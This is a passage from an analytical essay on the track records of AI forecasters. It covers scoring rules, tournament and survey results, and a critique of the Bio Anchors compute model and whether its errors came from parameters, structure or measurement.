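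$$\frac{0.2\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}{0.2+0.5}\approx33\%$$

of the time. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore report 33%. Boeken and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nothing affects both the decision and the outcome, but an alarming AI system could easily affect both.

A better rule would keep the score earned until the condition failed, then extend later deadlines by an independent estimate of the delay. Forecasters should also have to declare that a condition has failed when it happens. If Kokotajlo thinks the pauses of 2026 broke his condition, he can say so now, but the excuse shouldn't count if he first offers it after a missed date in 2030.

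Finally, forecasters can give a probability that the condition will hold. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post asked for regular forecasts of policy to go with the ones about technology. At least one such number already exists. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group puts a 5–20% chance on AI 2040, its proposal for an internationally agreed slowdown, or something like it. If the chance of a slowdown were 20%, and the Automated Coder had a 10% chance of arriving by November 2027 despite one, Kokotajlo's 50% would become $0.8\times50\%+0.2\times10\%=42\%$. Because that forecast is unconditional, a grader could score it whatever the companies do, though a bad score wouldn't show whether he had misjudged the technology or the politics.

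## What the track records of AI forecasters show

Several groups of forecasters have made numerical predictions about the near future of AI, and many of these can now be compared with what happened. The most careful record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts in one of those subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

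### The tournament's first 38 answers

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, across three questions about benchmark scores and one about the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts had given 24.6%. That average is an improper score, but the groups rank the same way under the log score, with average penalties of 2.6 for superforecasters and 1.6 for experts.

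Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it on AI, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have done better because they understood AI, but people who work on a technology may also tend to expect a lot from it. Six results are too few to tell which explanation is right.

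Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the educated public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

Individual participants didn't beat two mechanical forecasts, though, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Insight hardly improves scores on such questions. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, someone who knows this exactly expects a Brier score of 0.0099, and someone who says 0% without thinking expects 0.0100.

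Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than a forecast of no change, but they weren't more accurate than extending the past trend. So anyone with a working model of AI progress should compare its forecasts with a trend line and the median of a group's forecasts before claiming that the model adds anything.

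The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already seen forecasters underestimate AI progress in contests he ran from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that results on benchmarks such as MATH fell far into the upper tail of both experts' and superforecasters' forecast distributions. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt. The contests support the tournament's result less than they seem to, because the tournament also used MATH and the same advances in language models probably surprised both sets of forecasters.

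### Accuracy up to 2025 and beliefs about 2100

The institute hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The most accurate participants did not give unusually low or high estimates of AI risk, so neither side can cite their accuracy as a reason for others to lower or raise their own estimates.

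A measured correlation near zero doesn't rule out a real one. If all 169 participants are in the calculation, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero is about

$$\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{169-3}}\approx\pm0.15$$

Luck in the accuracy scores also weakens the measured correlation. If a share $r$ of the variation in scores comes from lasting skill and the rest from luck, the measured correlation is only $\sqrt r$ times the correlation between skill and belief. With $r$ at 0.3, which is a guess, though not an absurd one for 38 questions, the interval widens to $\pm0.15/\sqrt{0.3}\approx\pm0.28$. A modest tendency for skilled forecasters to worry more, or less, would fit the data.

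More questions would narrow that interval, but they might not help anyone choose between the long-run estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The institute can't use short-range answers to choose between people who gave the same answers, however many it scores.

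Karger and colleagues suspect that people seek confirming evidence more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. They also found that strong believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were. This is decent evidence that these participants misjudged their colleagues, but weaker evidence that they misjudged AI. Someone using a model in which AI becomes dangerous only after it can do most research would also expect fairly ordinary years until then. Their forecasts would look the same as those of someone who had simply stopped being careful about distant dates.

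The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. The institute wants to find out whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk. That would be a better test, because the models' predictions differ more for 2030 than they did for 2024. It would still rest mostly on questions about other subjects unless the institute scored the AI questions separately, and the first batch had only a few of them.

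### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A far larger share of the questions in a survey by AI Digest were about recent AI progress. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's monthly newsletter. Of the 73% who said they had professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

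The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The last two columns give the error of the median and the error of assuming that nothing would change. The starting scores include o3, an OpenAI model whose results appeared while people were answering. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems, where a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts.

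| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 | 9 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 | 48 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 | 17 |
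| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 14 | 26 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

These medians beat a forecast of "no change" on everything except public concern, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified. This result is more impressive than the tournament's because most of these quantities changed a lot in a year, but it doesn't show that respondents would have beaten a trend line.

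The FrontierMath result also makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The median forecast was around 30% below the final score before o3 and around 10% too high after it. The combined median was almost exactly right because these errors offset each other. Both groups had good reasons for their forecasts at the time, since the first hadn't seen AI jump from 2% to about 25%, and the second had just seen it and expected more such jumps.

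Revenue was the biggest surprise. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent forecast growth by a factor of 3.4 from the old figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure could account for nearly half of the proportional error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8 in a year, while many respondents wrote that they had assumed growth of two to three times would continue.

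Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Pooled across questions, about 81% of the intervals for benchmarks contained the outcome, but only 65% of those for revenue and public concern did. The benchmark figure is very close to 80%, but there were only five benchmarks, so a few different scores could have changed it a lot. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the others.

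Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, detected overconfidence in his readers' forecasts before any of the questions had resolved. He asked them for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was about how well the best AI system would do against human participants in a programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result fell inside more than half of them, so at least half of the readers would be wrong. Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey. Comparing the ranges this way can't show which readers are wrong.

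The survey's rankings are harder to interpret than its medians. Of the AI Futures Project staff who took part and agreed to share their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. But 275 of the 413 answered after o3 was announced, so they had better information. Among the 138 who answered before it, Kokotajlo came eighth. Their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he kept his own entry anonymous. That was sensible, and most of the benchmark questions left him little room for judgement. Still, people shouldn't grade forecasts that bear on their own views if someone else can do it.

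The AI Futures Project says that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest the world is on track for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, the respondents' median date. The qualifier is justified, because respondents who expected it after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better on average, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and, for the first time, coding uplift. Entries closed on 25 January, but nobody can grade most of the answers until the year ends. Accurate forecasts of uplift would bear more directly on Kokotajlo's model than accurate forecasts of FrontierMath scores.

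### The risk category that OpenAI removed

The 2025 survey also had four questions about risk. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated the company's models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise to the next level by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
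| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so its rating could no longer rise, and the survey's organisers resolved the question as "N/A". The average Brier score on the other three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. With the fourth question included, the average would have been 0.23 if it had resolved no, which is better than answering 50% every time, and 0.28 if it had resolved yes.

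The persuasion question depended on OpenAI continuing to publish one rating. It could have included a fallback, such as having a named outside panel apply the 2023 definition if OpenAI dropped the rating. But the panel would have needed access to the models and money to test them, and it would have had to decide what "high" meant without knowing how OpenAI had intended to apply it. A fallback might still be better than voiding the question, particularly if a company is more likely to drop a category when its models are about to reach a higher level. In that case, the questions that can still be scored give a biased picture.

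The three resolved questions measured how OpenAI classified its own models, and some respondents gave lower probabilities because they thought the company would be reluctant to report a higher risk. A wrong forecast could therefore come from misjudging either the models or the company. Epoch AI thinks the bigger error on biological and related risks was about the models. Many respondents doubted that AI could invent a new kind of threat, and they seem to have been right. But the definition of "high" also covered giving meaningfully better help to someone with basic training, and they underestimated AI's ability to do that.

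Even if everyone had agreed on the ratings, they would have measured capability rather than harm. A model could be capable of helping a beginner make a biological weapon without anyone using it to do so, and all four ratings could reach "critical" in a year with no attacks. To estimate harm from capability, a forecaster also needs to know how many people would try, how well the company's safeguards work and what would stop the attackers later.

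Suppose a survey asked about the harm directly, for example whether an AI-enabled cyberattack would close a hospital for a week. Criminals break into a hospital's network and force it to close for a week, and investigators find that they used a chatbot to write the emails that fooled its staff. One grader counts this as AI-enabled, but another doesn't, because she thinks the criminals would have succeeded without the chatbot. A forecaster who said 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49 from the first grader and 0.09 from the second. The graders can't rerun the attack without the chatbot to settle the question, whereas graders who dispute a few points on a benchmark can usually rerun the test.

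Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters should also allow for the chance that investigators will miss AI's role in an attack. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI-assisted attack, and that investigators would trace AI's role only half the time, the best forecast to report is 15%. This is an honest forecast of the official answer, but readers who take it as the probability of the attack will think the risk is half as large as the forecaster believes.

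Capability questions have faulty criteria too. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. The final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven problems. For FrontierMath, the starting score came from OpenAI's own tests and the final one came from Epoch AI, whose tests often give lower scores. These faults can move a score by several points, whereas a disagreement about whether AI caused a disaster can change the answer from no to yes.

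When a forecast uses a vague concept, someone has to judge whether it came true. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. The question will probably get a clear answer, but forecasting it partly means predicting what Bostrom will count as artificial general intelligence.

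### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month. It resolves some questions by a vote of its own members. In one survey, members predicted what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) points out that the institute had reported these answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave "rapid" progress a 23% chance.

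A forecaster's own view of AI progress can differ widely from their forecast of the panel's vote. Someone may be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Someone certain of rapid progress might expect only 70% of the panel to agree. After readers complained, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. This reporting error was easier to fix than a flaw in the question would have been, because the old answers are still valid forecasts of the vote.

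Some of the panel's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 already have partial outcomes. The revenue and work figures below come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd is a member of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours in May |
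| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn in July |

The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. It would have to double about every seven months to reach the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project had recently adopted a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, which implies about six hours by then. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That one measurement doesn't prove the faster trend, but progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' median to be too high.

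The programming benchmark had only 15 problems in the relevant set. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post noted that the four leading models had each solved just one, and three between them. GPT-5.2 then solved five, about three more than the experts' forecast of 14%, or about two problems. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. The forecast was clearly too low, but five successes out of 15 would fit an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%, so that result is a poor measure of how much AI had improved.

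If medians are well calibrated, each outcome has an even chance of landing above its median. Three independent outcomes would all land above their medians one time in eight, but if all three depend on the overall pace of AI progress, the chance could be close to one in two. Three medians that were too low are therefore modest evidence of a general bias. The Olympiad, the tournament's benchmarks and Steinhardt's contests strengthen the case, though they too depend on how fast AI has been improving.

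In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. By his count, three of his forecasts fell inside his intervals and two were too low. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, and he says it hasn't. An article about underestimated progress naturally concentrates on questions where progress was fast, so grading the panel fairly requires every resolved question, including less striking ones about hiring and data centres.

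Scoring forecasts also requires settled answers. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but mathematicians may take several years to validate the proof. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. If graders accept the result, his log score will be 2.7, where lower is better. If they require full validation by the deadline, he might score 0.07, even if the proof is correct.

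The panel has somewhat raised its estimates of AI's likely impact by 2040. The institute asked members twice, nine months apart, to rate that impact on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters, who had been further behind, moved about twice as far. It is unclear whether members moved because of their missed forecasts, and there may never be a satisfactory way to grade the impact question.

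### Sixty-nine predictions without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following 12 months and grades them in public. By its 2026 edition it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

Those figures don't show whether the predictions were good, because the record contains no probabilities. If the forecasters had thought each prediction had a 25% chance of coming true, they should have expected about 17 hits, and 33 would suggest they had been far too cautious. If they had thought each had a 90% chance, they should have expected about 62. If partial hits count as misses, the Brier score would be 0.39 for someone who had given every prediction a 10% chance, 0.25 for 48%, and 0.43 for 90%.

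A hit rate also depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* observes that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are like whether the sun will rise, so forecasters need to answer the same questions. The State of AI Report says most of its predictions concern events with low base rates, such as a particular takeover collapsing. If so, 48% is a very good result, but readers have to take the low base rates on trust, and the authors choose which events to predict. The record would be much more informative if a rival answered the same ten questions each year.

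The grades also involve judgement. One prediction was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The State of AI Report counted this as a hit because the model Kimi K3 came first on a leaderboard for web development, although it didn't lead overall. Another prediction was that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections. The report graded this a partial hit before the November elections, because data centres had become a campaign issue and critics had won primaries. The report publishes its reasons, so anyone can object, and it warns readers to be suspicious of partial hits. The latest batch of ten predictions had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

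Many of the misses came true later. In 2018 the report predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A miss was the correct grade for a one-year deadline, but giving a probability for each of the next five years could have earned the authors credit for the same insight and shown readers how early they expected it to happen.

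The report compares its results by subject, with 75% for industry and 38% for investment, counting partial hits as half. The investment figure is based on only four predictions, of which one was a hit and one a partial hit. One more hit among the four would have raised it to 63%. The difference may be real, since takeovers depend on a few people's decisions, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

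### What a good record says about a different question

Superforecasters became known for their success with geopolitical questions, which people often cite as a reason to trust them about AI. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies that could support this, many of them with poor analysis. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The review also corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The study behind that claim tested the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts, so it doesn't show how well any individual superforecaster does.

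A rough calculation shows how quickly a record loses value in a new field. Suppose someone's score is $z$ standard deviations above average. As before, let $r$ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill, and let $c$ be the correlation between skill in the old field and skill in the new one. Their expected advantage in the new field is

$$c\sqrt r\,z$$

standard deviations. Take someone who scored two standard deviations above average, better than about 98% of people. If $r$ and $c$ are both 0.3, the expected advantage is 0.33, which is better than only about 63% of people. The inputs are guesses, but higher ones don't rescue the argument entirely. With both at 0.6, the figure is about 82%.

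Forecasts of AI catastrophe probably have a low $c$ with most of the questions in these records, because the chance of losing control of AI depends on how AI systems behave when people can no longer correct them and on how governments and companies respond. Even an excellent forecaster of benchmarks or revenue may know nothing about either.

Nearly all the AI results also come from a short period, 2021 to 2026, when progress was mostly faster than forecasters expected. Anyone who habitually expected more progress than the crowd would have looked good in Steinhardt's contests, in the tournament and on the expert panel, whether or not they could have recognised a slowdown. The AI Digest respondents slightly overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, so the habit would not have helped there. A proper test of the habit would need a few years in which AI progress fell below its trend.

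## Finding whether a parameter, the structure or the measurement failed

Most of the missed AI forecasts in the previous section were too low. Three different faults can produce that pattern in a working model's forecasts, so anyone revising the model has to find the cause first. In a parameter failure, the structure is sound but a number is wrong. In a structural failure, the model omits or misdescribes a mechanism that matters. In a measurement failure, the instrument that supplies the data doesn't measure what the model needs.

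Kokotajlo's medians for coding uplift imply a rise from 2x in August 2026 to 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June. Each of the hypothetical results below would call for a different response.

| Results | January | June | Likely failure |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Slower, steady growth | 2.5x | 3.25x | Parameter |
| Growth that fades | 2.5x | 2.75x | Structure |
| Staff survey | 3x | 5x | Measurement |
| Timed experiment on the same staff | 1.5x | 1.5x | Measurement |

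If growth is slower but steady, a doubling time of about 8.5 months instead of five fits both results. The January result alone gives that value, which then predicts the June result, and this is good evidence that only the number was wrong. If growth fades, the doubling time rises from 8.5 months to more than 22, so no constant value fits and the formula probably needs a mechanism that slows growth. If the survey and the experiment disagree, changing the doubling time would be a mistake, because they can't both be measuring the speedup that the model needs. Real results would be less tidy. If each figure could be off by 0.3x, steady and fading growth would be hard to tell apart by June.

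Hans Moravec, an AI scientist, made a clear structural error in 1988 when he predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match his estimate of the brain's. Computers reached his 2010 figure in 2008, and his estimate for the brain was within a factor of about a hundred of later ones, which would have delayed his date by only a few years. But he hadn't allowed for training, which takes vastly more computation than running a neural network, so a computer that could run a brain-sized network was nowhere near powerful enough to train one. More accurate estimates of computing power and the brain would not have corrected this omission.

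### Signs that the frame is failing

Showing that a frame is failing is harder, because its holder can nearly always repair the model and keep the frame. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging frames, which he called research programmes, by their repairs. He called a programme progressive if the repairs that explain surprises also make new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the repairs only explain what has already happened.

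Newton's theory of gravity provides an example of each kind of repair. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. They also supposed that an unseen planet was making Mercury stray from its predicted path, but nobody ever found one. Einstein's theory later gave the correct orbit for Mercury without an extra planet.

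A frame is probably failing if its forecasts keep missing in the same direction, repairs to it explain only past events, and people using a rival frame predicted the surprising events without having to repair theirs. Misses in one direction are weak evidence by themselves, because a single wrong growth rate can make every forecast too low. The rival's supporters deserve credit only for predictions they made in advance and in enough detail that they could have been proved wrong.

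### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

Bio Anchors is a good test case because people criticized it in detail before most of the data came in. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote it in 2020 to estimate when someone would first train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

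Cotra's main approach began with the brain, which probably does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. She assumed that AI would be somewhat less efficient and would need $10^{16}$. She then used results from past machine-learning projects to estimate how much computation it would take to train a network of that size. The estimate depended on the horizon, her term for how long an AI in training must wait to learn whether an action worked. The wait is a second for a gambler at a slot machine and may be ten years for someone starting a company. Cotra considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, and each step up multiplied the computation needed for training by a thousand.

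She also considered three other anchors. One was the computation a human brain does while growing up. Another was the computation done by all animals with neurons during evolution, which she estimated as if they were all nematode worms. The last treated the human genome as a set of parameters to train.

Cotra weighted these anchors by how plausible she found them and estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for the computation. In 2020 a dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP. She assumed the price would halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP. From this she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

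### The report card

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended the model to simulate how AI could speed up its own development. He estimated that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) as AI able to do 20% of them. His version brought the median date forward by ten years, to 2043.

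Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, draws on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compared Davidson's growth rates with data from Epoch AI. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra. Davidson and Cotra both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x.

In 2020, training the most advanced language model, GPT-3, had taken about $10^{23}$ FLOP. If transformative AI needed a trillion times more effective compute, or twelve orders of magnitude, the number of years to get there would be

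$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}\approx 22\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7}\approx 12$$

The same calculation gives a date for each of Cotra's anchors. The weights are the ones Alexander lists, which add up to 90%.

| Anchor | FLOP needed | Weight | Year at 3.6x | Year at 10.7x |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human lifetime | $10^{24}$ | 5% | 2022 | 2021 |
| Network, horizon of minutes | $10^{30}$ | 20% | 2033 | 2027 |
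| Network, horizon of hours | $10^{33}$ | 30% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Network, horizon of years | $10^{36}$ | 15% | 2043 | 2033 |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Training runs passed the lifetime anchor years ago without producing transformative AI, which is evidence against that anchor. The date for the most heavily weighted anchor moves from 2038 to 2030.

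These dates assume constant growth, which Cotra didn't expect. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5x a year. With 3.6x until 2025 and 2.5x afterwards, covering twelve orders of magnitude would take until the late 2040s, not far from her median. The measured 10.7x growth may also slow when companies can no longer raise their spending so quickly, which would make the dates in the last column too early.

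Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error in the growth rate. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3x as efficient each year, which implied that physical computation would grow about 2.8x. The measured rates were 3.0x for algorithms and 3.6x for physical computation. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms make up about three-quarters of the gap. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had allowed for. If we correct only the algorithmic figure, the twelve orders of magnitude take 13 years instead of 22.

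Cotra based that figure mainly on a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early classifier, fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7x a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she thought progress was easier on a narrow task with a clear score than on transformative AI. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the algorithmic error, and the study's rate accounts for the rest. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

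A measurement failure made the parameter wrong. Hernandez and Brown measured how little compute people needed to repeat an old result, but Cotra needed to know how fast algorithms were improving for the most advanced systems. Astral Codex Ten reports that later research found apparent algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

### Did only a parameter fail?

Alexander concludes that one badly estimated parameter ruined a model that was otherwise impressively right. Cotra correctly predicted that companies would spend heavily on computing power, and he credits her with predicting the size of 2025's largest training run almost exactly. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, he got a date of 2030.

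But nobody can check the 2030 date against an outcome yet. It matches what many people in the field now expect, but they could be wrong. Cotra's 10% chance by 2031 hasn't resolved either.

In the recalculation, the new growth rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP. That reduction equals about three and a half years of growth at 10.7x a year. Crox based it on the estimate that AI in 2024 could already automate roughly 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is a judgement with little data behind it.

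The 2030 date comes from Davidson's model, which, unlike Cotra's, includes a mechanism for AI speeding up its own development. Alexander points out that this speedup has barely begun, so it can't explain why progress has been so fast. That seems right, but the mechanism still accounts for some of the difference between 2052 and 2030.

Both models assume that, at any given time, better algorithms multiply the value of computation by the same factor in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without various innovations. Most innovations helped about equally at every scale, and their combined gain was less than tenfold. The major exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which modern language models use. The LSTM needed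 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At the scale of 2017's training runs, it needed an estimated 77 times as much.

An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. If they are right, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress results from larger training runs. Algorithmic progress would then slow when growth in computation slows, and a model that leaves out this link would give dates that are too early. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, though, so the figures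 for large training runs are extrapolations.

The corrected rate is also uncertain. An algorithmic gain of 22,000 times over 11 years is 2.5x a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the total may be about ten times too high, which would lower the rate to 2.0x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of 4x to 8x a year, some with intervals as wide as 1x to 10x, and reports that it lacked the data to test whether the rate depends on scale. If physical computation grows 3.6x a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 14 years with algorithmic gains of 2.0x a year, and between nine and ten years with gains of 5x. Both are much shorter than 22 years, so Cotra's growth rate was almost certainly too low, but 10.7x is only one estimate of the true rate.

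Raising the rate also reveals a problem that the low value hid. Cotra compared human inventions with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, to estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* highlights a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who points out that most of these comparisons have little to do with AI algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

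At 1.3x a year, algorithms improve by a factor of 190 in 20 years, which is small beside anchors that span seventeen orders of magnitude. At 3.0x a year, the factor is about 3.5 billion, so two people who ran the same model in 2000 and 2020 would disagree by more than nine orders of magnitude about how much computation the 2020 algorithms needed. Changing the growth rate can't solve this, because the model doesn't tie its comparison with the brain to the algorithms of a particular year. The failure is structural, though it would matter less if direct evidence about current AI systems replaced the biological comparison, as it partly did in Crox's recalculation.

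### What the critics had predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in December 2021. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI will need, just as the brain's power consumption of 20 watts is no guide to an AI's electricity bill. He also expected people to build human-level AI in a way that used computation differently, which a steady improvement in efficiency couldn't represent. As a test, he said Cotra's rate implied that people could have trained a pre-2017 design to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice the computation. The 77-fold gap that Gundlach and colleagues estimated suggests he was right to find this implausible.

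Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report didn't make. He valued the report for putting bounds on the date, without assuming that anyone would build AI the way it described. If we read it as an upper bound, AI arriving early wouldn't count against it. But Cotra had also published a median, and people who relied on it would have been badly misled if AI arrived in 2030.

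According to Astral Codex Ten, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by early 2026. AI systems had begun to improve by computing more while answering a question, but Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain the model's error and affected a quantity Cotra wasn't measuring. The last point could equally support Yudkowsky, because a model that leaves out an important source of progress has an incomplete structure, even if the effect has been modest so far.

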